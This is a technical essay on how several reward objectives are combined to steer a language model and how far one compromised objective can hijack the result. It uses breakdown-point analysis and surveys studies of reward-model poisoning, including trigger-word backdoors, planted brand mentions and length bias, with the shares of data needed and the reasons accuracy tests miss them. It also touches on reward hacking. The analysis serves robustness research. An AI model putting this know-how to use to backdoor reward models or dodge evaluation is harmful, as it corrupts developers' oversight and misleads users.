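# Can one compromised objective hijack multi-objective steering of a language model?

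## How several objectives steer one language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on a very large body of text makes the model fluent but does not determine how it should answer a request. Developers therefore steer it afterwards, usually towards several qualities at once. Common examples are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about making a poison is also harmful.

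Each such quality is an *objective*. A separate component represents it, either a model that scores responses for that quality or a copy of the language model fine-tuned for it. An *aggregation rule* combines the outputs of these components into one score, one training update or one probability distribution. Researchers often download the components instead of building them, so one could be faulty or controlled by someone with an interest in the outcome. How far that component could shift the combined behaviour depends on how the components are combined.

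### Policies and reward models

Here a language model is a *policy* π, a probability distribution over all possible responses y to a given prompt. The model before steering is the *reference policy*, π_ref.

A *reward model* gives a response a numerical score r(y). It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training data are comparisons: people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those choices to scores. Under it, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

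exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and also prove that the best policy stays the same. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to an added constant. The constant cancels between responses when a rule adds scores up, but it matters when a rule compares scores across objectives, for instance by taking the lowest of the three. A 0.7 for honesty and a 0.7 for helpfulness mean the same thing only if somebody has put both on a common scale.

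Some developers have moved away from reward models of this type. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping them for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the language model itself grades responses using a written rubric, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improves both its grading and its answers.

### Trading reward against distance from the reference

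Training a policy only to maximise the reward model's score works badly. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the policy drifts away from such text or collapses onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual remedy is to penalise the policy for its distance from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

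With several objectives, the typical approach, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes it, is to combine the reward models into a weighted sum, r(y) = Σ w_i r_i(y), with weights w_i that are non-negative and add up to one. The quantity to maximise for each prompt is then

average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the number β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the reference. The policy that maximises it has an exact formula, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it.

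1. Write both terms as one average under π, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
2. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm. The expression becomes −β times the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The expression is now β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_opt).
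4. Z does not depend on π, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π = π_opt.

So the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(Σ w_i r_i(y) / β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) also needs only the fact that KL divergence is non-negative. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists were using it by 2007. According to Dymetman, the people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

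The weights w_i set how much a point on one objective counts relative to a point on another. A large value of the parameter β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, while a small value concentrates it on the responses with the highest combined score. Because the sum is inside an exponential, each objective multiplies the probability of a response by its own factor, exp(w_i r_i(y)/β). A modest score difference can therefore become a large probability ratio when β is small. Training only approximates this optimum, since no one can compute Z by summing over every possible response.

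### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and T, and three reward models score them between 0 and 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| T | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

A is good on all three objectives, B is the most helpful but somewhat harmful, and C is honest and safe but not very helpful. T is bad on all of them. An adversary would like users to receive T, and will control the honesty model. The scores above come from the three models before any interference.

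With equal weights A wins. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 25%, the formula yields these probabilities:

| β | A | B | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 25.2% | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.4% | 9.9% | 37.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 96.6% | under 0.1% | 3.4% | under 0.1% |

Changing the weights can change the winner. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.05 on each of the other objectives, B beats A by 0.86 to 0.80. With 0.5 on honesty and 0.25 on each of the others, C wins by 0.80 to 0.775. T scores lower than each of its rivals on all three objectives, so no set of non-negative weights can make it win unless the scores change.

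### Combining rewards during training

The most direct way to combine objectives is through the policy's training reward. Each reward model scores a sampled response, the training code adds the weighted scores, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable.

The order in which rewards are added and rescaled affects how much each objective counts. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, sums each response's rewards, and then rescales the sums by the group's mean and standard deviation. An objective whose scores vary widely can therefore outweigh the others. GDPO, a later variant, *normalises* each objective's scores to mean zero and standard deviation one before adding them.

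Even so, equal weights need not mean equal influence. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a finely graded reward for accuracy and an all-or-nothing reward for correct format. Under GDPO, only 8.8% of outputs had the correct format with equal weights, compared with 97.5% when format had a weight of 0.9. The format reward had often been the same for every response in a group, and normalisation cannot create differences between identical rewards.

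Choosing weights is thus partly guesswork. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, and sets the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, may still get behaviour they did not intend. Changing the weights also normally requires another training run. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a single model that reads the desired weights at the start of the prompt.

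### Scoring candidates at generation time

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward models as it generates. The simplest method, *best-of-n*, draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest combined score. In the example with n = 4, best-of-n returns A whenever A is among the four draws, which happens 68% of the time. It returns T only when all four draws are T, which happens once in 256 attempts.

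Best-of-n depends only on the order of the combined scores, so the result would be the same whether A led C by 0.03 or 0.3. The method also limits how far the policy can move, since it can return only what the reference policy has produced. A common formula puts its KL divergence from the reference at log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4, while the exact value in the example is 0.59. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the gap between the formula and the true divergence can grow without limit. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, for any n, but the formula keeps rising as n grows, so it is safer to treat the formula as an upper bound.

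Waiting for n complete responses is slow, so *controlled decoding* steers the response as it is written. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer, which predicts the average reward an unfinished response would earn if the reference policy wrote the rest. The tokenwise version multiplies the probability of each possible next token by exp(λV), where V is the scorer's prediction with that token added and λ corresponds to 1/β. The blockwise version samples several short continuations from the reference policy, keeps the one with the highest prediction, and repeats. When the task was only to write longer replies, choosing among six blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-n with fifty full responses.

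Prefix scorers for different objectives combine easily, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. Mudgal and colleagues tried this with a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness, which made replies longer when used alone. Adding a second scorer that penalised length returned replies to their normal length without any retraining, but it lowered their quality somewhat, as judged by another model.

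### Mixing the predictions of several models

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces *multi-objective decoding*, in which each objective has its own fine-tuned language model and the reward models need not be present. In its usual form, the method raises each model's probability for a token to the power w_i and multiplies the results, which gives a weighted geometric mean. It then picks the token with the largest product.

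Multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the policy that training on the weighted sum of rewards aims for. A model that has reached its optimum for objective i gives a response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β). Raising this to the power w_i and multiplying over all objectives gives π_ref(y) exp(Σ w_i r_i(y)/β), because the weights add up to one. The optimal policy for the weighted sum is proportional to the same expression. This match holds for whole responses, and only if all the models started from the same reference policy, used the same β and reached their optimum. Multiplying token by token is an approximation.

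In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and three objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour), multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. It did worse than training on the weighted sum when balancing harmlessness against humour.

An ordinary average of the models' probabilities can pick a different winner than their geometric mean. In the example with β = 0.1, treating each response as a single token, the helpfulness model gives B 72%, the honesty model gives C 84%, and the harmlessness model splits almost evenly between A and C. The geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, gives A 52%, as before. The ordinary average gives C 45% and A only 29%. Statisticians call the geometric rule logarithmic pooling and the ordinary average linear pooling. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) notes that logarithmic pooling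 tends to produce the more concentrated distribution.

Running several models side by side is expensive, so developers increasingly train one model to imitate the mixture. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own responses and learns to match the next-token probabilities its teachers give at each point. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that distillation from separately trained specialists entirely replaced the earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards. The training loss determines which average the student learns. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) shows that minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences from student to teachers amounts to matching the teachers' weighted geometric mean. Wang and colleagues instead chose the ordinary average as their target, so that the student would keep tokens to which only one teacher gave a high probability.

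### Averaging the models' parameters

Finally, objectives can be combined inside the network. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tune one copy of a model per reward, all from the same starting point, and then take a weighted average of the copies, parameter by parameter: θ = Σ λ_i θ_i, where θ_i stands for all the parameters of copy i and the λ_i add up to one. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than any one of the copies, and changing the balance between rewards requires no further training.

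There is no general reason to expect averaging the copies' parameters to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical pattern in which, if the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it, the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the copies do on average. In their summarisation tests, averaging two copies gave a slightly worse range of trade-offs on news articles than repeated training on weighted sums of the rewards, and a slightly better range on Reddit posts.

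Shi and colleagues prove that the regularity is not guaranteed in general. One of their examples uses attention layers, which multiply two sets of parameters together. Flipping the sign of both sets leaves the product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged, but averaging the flipped copy with an unflipped one seriously damages the model. For the same reason, nobody can work out what an averaged model would answer from the twelve scores in the example. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes the gains from merging large language models as less reliable than the gains from merging models that stay close together, and uses merging only to give distillation a better starting point.

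## What counts as a hijack, and how the breakdown point measures it

An objective is *compromised* when an adversary controls the scores it sends to the aggregation rule. The adversary may have tampered with the reward model's training data, built the model, or replaced the model file. How much harm the adversary can do depends on which scores it can report, on which prompts, and what it knows about the other objectives.

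### What the adversary controls

How much a compromised objective can change the outcome depends heavily on the range of scores it may report. For the four responses in the earlier example, with equal weights and β = 0.1, an honesty model that may report any number can score T at 3 and the others at 0, which raises T's probability from 0.1% to 99.4%. *Clipping* forces every score into a fixed range before the rule combines them. With a range of 0 to 1, the adversary can help T most by scoring it 1 and the others 0. T's mean is then 0.47, compared with 0.57 for A, and T's probability is 18.4%.

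Some adversaries control the scores on every prompt, and others only on prompts that contain a trigger, such as a rare phrase. A reward model with a trigger is hard to catch because it is accurate on nearly every test. Averages also hide the harm. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a complete takeover on those prompts changes the average behaviour by at most 0.01%, so harm should be measured separately on triggered prompts.

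An adversary who can see the other objectives' scores can choose the smallest false score that works. Helpfulness and harmlessness together give A 1.7 points and T only 0.4, so if the honesty model scores everything else 0, any score above 1.3 puts T in front. An adversary who knows only that the other two models score between 0 and 1 has to allow for a deficit of up to 2 points, and so would score T above 2. Seeing the other scores therefore mostly helps the adversary avoid notice when scores are unbounded, but when scores are clipped it also shows which targets are within reach.

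*Reward hacking* can produce the same symptoms without an adversary. A reward model overrates some responses by mistake, and training leads the policy to produce them more often. In an honest conflict, the objectives measure different things correctly and disagree. In the example, the helpfulness model rates B above C, the honesty model rates C above B, and neither is wrong. A score of 0.9 for C could be a fair judgement, a mistake or a deliberate falsehood, and we can't tell which from the number alone. A worst-case bound applies in all three cases because it holds for every possible output. The choice of remedy still depends on the cause, because removing an honest objective that disagrees with the rest discards information.

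### Capture, displacement and obstruction

*Capture*, a hijack in the strict sense, means that the compromised objective raises the probability of its target response above a stated threshold. The threshold must be higher than the target's probability when no objective is compromised. At β = 1, for instance, T has a probability of 16.3% with three honest objectives, so a threshold of 15% would give a false positive.

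*Displacement* is the distance between the policies with and without the compromise, whatever the adversary wanted. A standard measure is the *total variation distance*, which Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets S.

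When there are finitely many responses, this equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no response in common. In the clipped attack above, T gains 18.3 percentage points and B gains 3.3, while A and C together lose the same total, so the displacement is 0.22.

*Obstruction* means that the system stops doing its job, whether by refusing, abstaining or failing to learn. A reward model that returns an undefined value can stop a training run, because any sum that includes the value is undefined too.

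A system can resist one of these and suffer another. If the scores stay clipped but β is lowered to 0.01, the policy nearly always picks the response with the highest mean. The honesty model cannot raise T's probability above 0.01%. But if it scores B at 1 and the rest at 0, B's mean is 0.77 against 0.57 for A, and the policy switches from A to B almost every time. The displacement is close to 1, although T almost never appears. An adversary whose target was B would count this as a capture.

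Suppose the system uses a veto instead of the mean. It returns a response only if every objective scores it at least 0.5, and refuses if no response qualifies. A and C pass. The honesty model can't capture the system with T, because the other two objectives block it. But it can obstruct the system completely by scoring every response 0, which makes the system refuse every request.

Obstruction during training is not necessarily the safe failure either. A run that makes no progress leaves the policy at the reference policy, which gives T 25% in the example, more than the 18.4% that the honesty model could achieve at β = 0.1 with false scores within the clipped range.

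### The breakdown point

How many components must an adversary control to do a given amount of damage? Statisticians have long asked a similar question about bad data. Frank Hampel introduced the *breakdown point* in a 1968 dissertation, and David Donoho and Peter Huber published the version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, restate that version. For a list of n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a rule F that turns them into a single number, it is

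ε*(F, x) = (1/n) · min{ m : sup |F(y) − F(x)| = ∞ },

where the supremum covers every list y that differs from x in at most m entries. In other words, find the smallest number of entries that somebody has to replace to move the result as far as they like, and divide by n. Here the entries are the scores that n reward models give to one response, and F is the aggregation rule.

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n. Adding nc to a single score moves the mean by c, and c can be as large as the adversary wants. Changing A's honesty score from 0.7 to 300.7 raises its mean from 0.8 to 100.8.

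The median of three scores withstands one replacement because it stays between the two remaining honest scores, but two replacements can move it to any value. In general, an adversary must replace ⌊(n+1)/2⌋ of n scores to do this, where the brackets mean rounding down. The breakdown point is therefore 2/3 for three scores, 3/5 for five and 1/2 for any even number.

The failure is abrupt. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* (Davies and Gather, 2005) describes a sample of 20 points near zero, which an adversary moves one at a time about 200 units to the right. After nine moves the median is still near zero, but after the tenth it is about 100, halfway between the two groups.

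Some authors count the largest harmless number of replacements instead of the smallest harmful one. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses this convention, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 0 and the median one just below 1/2. The two conventions differ by one replacement, which matters little in a large sample but a lot with three objectives.

No *translation-equivariant* rule can have a breakdown point above about 1/2. A rule is translation-equivariant if adding a constant c to every input adds c to the output, as with the mean and the median. This property is natural to require when nobody knows where the zero of the scale should be.

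1. Start with x and add c to half of the entries. Call the new list y.
2. Suppose the rule can withstand n/2 replacements. Then F(y) is within some fixed distance M of F(x), no matter how large c is.
3. Subtract c from every entry of y. The half that moved is back where it started and the other half has moved down, so this list also differs from x in n/2 entries. Its output must also be within M of F(x).
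4. By translation equivariance, that output is F(y) − c. So F(y) and F(y) − c are both within M of F(x), which is impossible once c is greater than 2M.

The proof works because nothing in y shows which half is genuine. For odd n, the same argument needs one extra replacement. The exact upper bound is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, and the median reaches it. The bound has been known since 1982, as Rousseeuw (2005) recounts in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

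### When nothing can go to infinity

The ceiling applies only when the range of the answer is unknown. Davies and Gather point out that a breakdown point of 1 is possible if the range is known. For example, the mean of scores clipped to between 0 and 1 always stays in that range, so by the classical definition it does not break down even when all the objectives are compromised. The classical definition is clearly not useful in this case.

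Xuming He (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, shows how easy it is to get such a result. Any estimator computed from n observations can have its output capped at n and −n. It can then no longer go to infinity, so it never breaks down, although it may be no more useful than before. He advises following the spirit of the definition, which is to find the smallest amount of contamination that makes the estimate uninformative or unusable.

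Policies have the same problem, because the total variation distance between two of them cannot exceed 1. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, considers a similar case, in which the result is a direction in space and the distance between two directions is also limited. Tyler suggests replacing infinity with the largest possible distance. This is too strict for steered language models. The formula for the best policy gives a positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce, so two such policies always overlap and their distance never reaches 1.

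Another suggestion, from Davies and Gather's *Rejoinder*, is to choose a distance that grows without limit as the result approaches a particular failure, such as a policy that always returns T. This works with unbounded scores, where the equal-weight mean of three objectives has a breakdown point of 1/3, but not with clipped scores. Even if all three objectives score T at 1 and everything else at 0, T has a probability of 99.99% at β = 0.1. This is still short of certainty, so the distance is finite and, by this measure, the rule has not broken down.

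It seems better to state how much damage counts than to require infinite damage. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) do this in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* for rules that merge many rankings into one. They calculate the contamination needed for every level of damage, because distances between rankings are bounded. In one example with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the distribution reversed more than half of the pairs in the merged ranking.

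The *threshold breakdown point* of Ke and Avella Medina applies the idea to a finite list of inputs. For a threshold η > 0 it is

BP_η(F, x) = (1/n) · min{ m : |F(y) − F(x)| ≥ η for some y that differs from x in at most m entries }.

Letting η go to infinity gives back the classical definition. They also turn the question round and ask for the largest shift that m replacements can cause, which they call the *m-sensitivity*. For response A, with honest scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and a permitted range of 0 to 1, the largest shifts are:

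| Compromised scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the scores are combined by their mean, an adversary must control one score to move the result by 0.2 and all three to move it by 0.6. With the median, the adversary must control two scores in either case. So with clipped scores, the median protects better than the mean against a compromised minority and worse against a compromised majority. The classical definition doesn't capture this difference, because by its standard neither rule ever fails.

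Clipping helps most when there are many inputs. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) considers the average of a loss that is always 0 or 1. Adding outliers to the honest data changes this average by at most twice the outliers' share of the total. That limit is 0.002 with 10 outliers among 10,000 data points, but 0.67 with one compromised objective among three, which guarantees very little because the average can only range from 0 to 1.

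The threshold definition extends from a single score to the policy. Each input is one objective's full list of scores, and the output is the probability of T. At β = 0.1 with clipped scores, a compromised helpfulness model can raise that probability to 10.7%, the honesty model to 18.4% and the harmlessness model to 26.9%. Any two together can raise it above 96%. The breakdown point for capture is therefore 1/3 if the threshold is 20% and 2/3 if it is 50%. The breakdown point assumes that the adversary controls the objective most useful to them, so an adversary who controls only the honesty model would still fail at the 20% threshold.

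Davies and Gather had argued that replacing infinity with a large number would spoil the simplicity of the definition, and they were right that it adds a complication, since somebody now has to choose the threshold and defend it. The threshold breakdown point also depends on the honest scores. Ke and Avella Medina find that it tends to be lower for samples with more extreme values, whereas the classical breakdown point does not depend on how the data are distributed. For a language model, this means that each prompt has its own breakdown point. A system may be hard to hijack on a prompt where one response is clearly best, but easy to hijack where two are nearly tied.

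### Small errors and large ones

The breakdown point concerns errors of any size in a substantial share of the inputs. In robust statistics, a separate tool, the *influence function*, measures the effect of contaminating a vanishingly small share of them. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Changing any one of A's scores by 0.05 moves the mean by 0.017. The median does not move if the changed score is the lowest, 0.7, but it moves by the full 0.05 if the changed score is the middle one, 0.8. The median is thus up to three times as sensitive as the mean to a small error, even though it tolerates a single enormous one.

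An estimator with a high breakdown point can still give a wrong result. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, prove that the median stays bounded as long as more than half of the data are good, but can converge to the wrong value if the bad data are all on one side. Suppose that 20% of a very large set of scores are bad and lie above all the good ones. The overall median is then the 62.5th percentile of the good scores (50/80) instead of their median. If the good scores follow a normal distribution, the error is about 0.32 standard deviations, and collecting more data of the same quality will not reduce it. An adversary can therefore cause a modest, lasting bias by corrupting a share of the data well below the breakdown point.

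When two options are nearly tied, a very small error may change the decision. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, examined leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. These leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, as reward models do. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the first and second places, both held by versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the runner-up had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, which uses carefully written questions and expert judges, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

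No score on Chatbot Arena approached infinity, and the two leaders were probably about equally good, so the swap did little harm. In steering, the effect of a small change in scores depends on how the policy uses them. A and C in the example are nearly tied. At β = 1, a small change in their means barely alters the policy, but best-of-n can switch completely from one to the other. A threshold on the combined score would not detect this switch, which is a good reason to set the threshold on the policy's behaviour.

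### From training data to the combined score

So far the adversary has controlled whole objectives, but often it can alter only some of the training data. It then has two stages to break: the training of each reward model on the data, and the aggregation rule that combines the reward models.

Tang and Phillips (2016), in *The Robustness of Estimator Composition*, study this arrangement in general. There are n separate data sets of k items each. A rule E₁ reduces every data set to one value, and a rule E₂ combines the n values. Let β₁ and β₂ be the breakdown points of the two rules as k and n grow (they have nothing to do with the β that penalises distance from the reference policy). Tang and Phillips prove that the breakdown point of the whole is at least β₁β₂, provided that all the limits exist. It is exactly β₁β₂ under further conditions:

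- E₁ can produce every possible value, and the share of data needed to force it to a value of the adversary's choice is the same as the share needed to carry it arbitrarily far.
- For every n there is some list of n values on which E₂ fails as soon as the adversary changes one more value than it can always tolerate.

The median meets both conditions. If E₁ and E₂ are both medians, each has a breakdown point of 1/2, and the combination has a breakdown point of 1/4. For example, suppose there are 101 data sets of 101 numbers each. The adversary needs to take over 51 of the 101 medians, and each of those requires corrupting 51 numbers. That is 51 × 51 = 2,601 numbers out of 10,201, or 25.5%.

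Corrupting 2,601 numbers is enough only if the adversary concentrates them in some of the data sets. Spread evenly, they come to about 26 per data set, and no median breaks. The adversary could even corrupt 50 numbers in every data set, nearly half of all the data, without taking over a single median. The figure of 1/4 therefore applies to an adversary who can choose where the corrupted numbers go. An adversary who can only corrupt numbers at random needs about twice as many.

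The condition on E₁ rules out cases where the two stages are weak in opposite directions. Suppose E₁ returns the 25th percentile and E₂ the 75th. Each has a breakdown point of 1/4, so the product is 1/16. But corrupting a quarter of the data can only drag E₁ down, while corrupting a quarter of the values can only push E₂ up. To move the final result in either direction, the adversary must corrupt a quarter of the inputs at one stage and three quarters at the other, so the true breakdown point is 3/16.

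It is less clear how far this carries over to reward models, but half of the argument still holds. If corrupting f comparisons is enough to make one reward model give the scores an adversary wants, and m such models are enough for a capture, then corrupting mf comparisons is enough. Suppose there are three reward models, each trained on 10,000 comparisons, and an adversary could control any one of them by corrupting 100. The 100 is only illustrative, since the real number is an empirical matter. If one model is enough to hijack the sum, the adversary needs to corrupt 100 of the 30,000 comparisons, or a third of one percent. An adversary who supplies the finished reward model doesn't need to corrupt any comparisons.

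The guarantee in the other direction does not carry over as easily when scores are bounded and failure means crossing a threshold. An adversary could shift every reward model's score in the same direction by slightly less than the amount that counts as a failure. No single model would have failed, but the mean would shift by about as much as each score. If the policy is near a tie, that could be enough to change its answer.

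Tang and Phillips also assume that the data sets are separate. Reward models for different objectives may well share training data or start from the same language model, so one corrupted item can affect several of them. Panels of language models that grade answers have a related problem. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between such judges are typical, and replaces the number of judges N with an effective number, N/(1 + (N − 1)γ), where γ measures their correlation. With γ = 0.5, nine judges count as 1.8. In *RoPoLL*'s analysis, the correlation leaves the breakdown structure unchanged but lowers the probability that the guarantee holds. This correction still takes the share of bad judges as given. If three reward models learn from the same 10,000 comparisons, an adversary who corrupts 100 of those comparisons has corrupted 1% of the data behind every objective, and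 there may be no honest majority left for any aggregation rule to use.

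## How a reward model is poisoned, and how much it takes

In experiments since 2023, adversaries have needed to alter between 0.3% and 5% of the training data, depending on the target and on what counts as success. This range is a better guide than the illustrative 100 corrupted comparisons in 10,000. The 0.3% figure comes from a test of a reward model alone. In one well-known case, changing the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model that trained it.

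### From altered labels to faulty scores

Anyone who labels comparisons can mark the worse response as better. If these false labels are scattered over ordinary prompts, honest labels on similar prompts mostly outweigh them. An adversary can avoid this by using a trigger, such as a rare phrase that appears only in prompts the adversary wrote. The adversary then supplies perhaps 0.5% of all labels, but all of the labels on prompts with the phrase. The reward model can fit both the honest and the false labels by ranking responses normally when the phrase is absent and reversing the ranking when it is present.

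Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using about 42,500 comparisons in which people had picked the more harmless of two responses. They added a trigger word to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons. They then measured how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the response people considered safer.

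| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

An accuracy of 73% is good for this data set, because people often disagree about which response is safer. A model that reversed all its judgements would score about 27%. When the trigger is present, the reward model does slightly worse than guessing with only 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, and its judgements are almost completely reversed with 5% poisoned. A model with 13 billion parameters was just as vulnerable.

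### Why accuracy tests miss the fault

A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only the middle column of the table, where nothing looks wrong. A few triggered prompts in the test set would not help the developer much. If 0.5% of the test prompts contained the trigger, the accuracy of the model with 0.5% poisoning would fall by about 0.15 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about one point on the 2,200 test comparisons.

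The problem is worse if the developer sets aside part of the poisoned data for testing, which is a common way to get a test set. The test set then also has false labels on the triggered prompts. The poisoned model matches 57.5% of these labels and a clean model only 26.7%, so the poisoned model scores slightly higher on the test.

Faults without a trigger can also escape notice, because accuracy is measured only on the kinds of comparison in the test. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured responses mentioning a company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. They added 2,000 to one data set (4.6%) and 3,500 to a larger one (1%). In 88% and 90% of cases respectively, the resulting reward models scored the planted kind of response above the one people had preferred. Clean reward models did so in 22% and 65%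 of cases. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons changed by no more than 0.1 points.

### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train policies with their poisoned reward models. The policies began to give harmful answers to triggered prompts only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

Part of the explanation is that the adversary has less control at this stage. It can mislabel the responses used to train the reward model, but in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The policy has to produce a harmful response before it can earn a reward for it, and the reward has to be large enough to change the policy's behaviour. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts is close to chance, so its errors in the two directions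 largely cancel out. Rando and Tramèr found that it scores harmful responses above harmless ones by a wider margin as the poisoned share grows.

The trigger must also appear in the prompts used to train the policy. The experiments assumed that developers reuse the same prompts for both stages, so 0.5% poisoning means one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. If a developer used fresh prompts from a trusted source, the policy would have little opportunity to learn the association. Conversely, a second pass over the prompts made the attack work at 3% poisoning, although less well than at 5%. An attack on a single topic, murder, also worked at 3% but hardly spread to other harmful topics.

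The size of the gap depends a lot on what the adversary wants. Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policies by drawing 32 responses to each prompt, fine-tuning on the one with the highest score, and repeating this three times. They counted an attack as successful if planted mentions became more frequent and appeared in responses to at least 10% of prompts. Attacks succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of data set, target and tone. The mentions reached at least 95% in ten combinations, all with a positive tone, and stayed at 3% or less in five others.

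The reward model can't promote something the policy almost never writes. If a mention occurs once in 1,000 responses, it will appear among 32 sampled responses for only about 3% of prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues also planted responses containing the desired mention in the examples used for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. This made their policies more likely to produce the mention from the start, so their success rate doesn't measure the effect of a poisoned reward model alone. They estimate that poisoning only the reward model would probably work if the clean policy already produced the mention more than 5.3% of the time.

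Any policy can write longer answers, and a small fault in a reward model that favored them had a large effect. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a harmlessness data set so that the longer response was marked as preferred. The reward model then scored the longer response higher in 50% of test comparisons, up from 42%. After PPO, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a clean policy. That share was 57% when they chose the flips at random from the suitable comparisons instead of selecting the most useful ones. When they targeted exclamation marks instead of length, the share of responses containing them rose from 1.7% to 76%.

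### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

The 0.3% figure comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful responses were, and flipped labels to either promote the lowest-scoring response or demote the highest-scoring one. Flipping about 90 labels gave both attacks a 100% success rate.

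This is an extreme case, because the attack aimed to move only one chosen response, a much narrower goal than reversing the reward model's judgement in general. The data set also contained many identical responses, so flips on copies of the target all pushed its score in the same direction. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once and did not train a policy on the result. In the same paper, attacks on reward models for two simulated robots succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% of the labels flipped.

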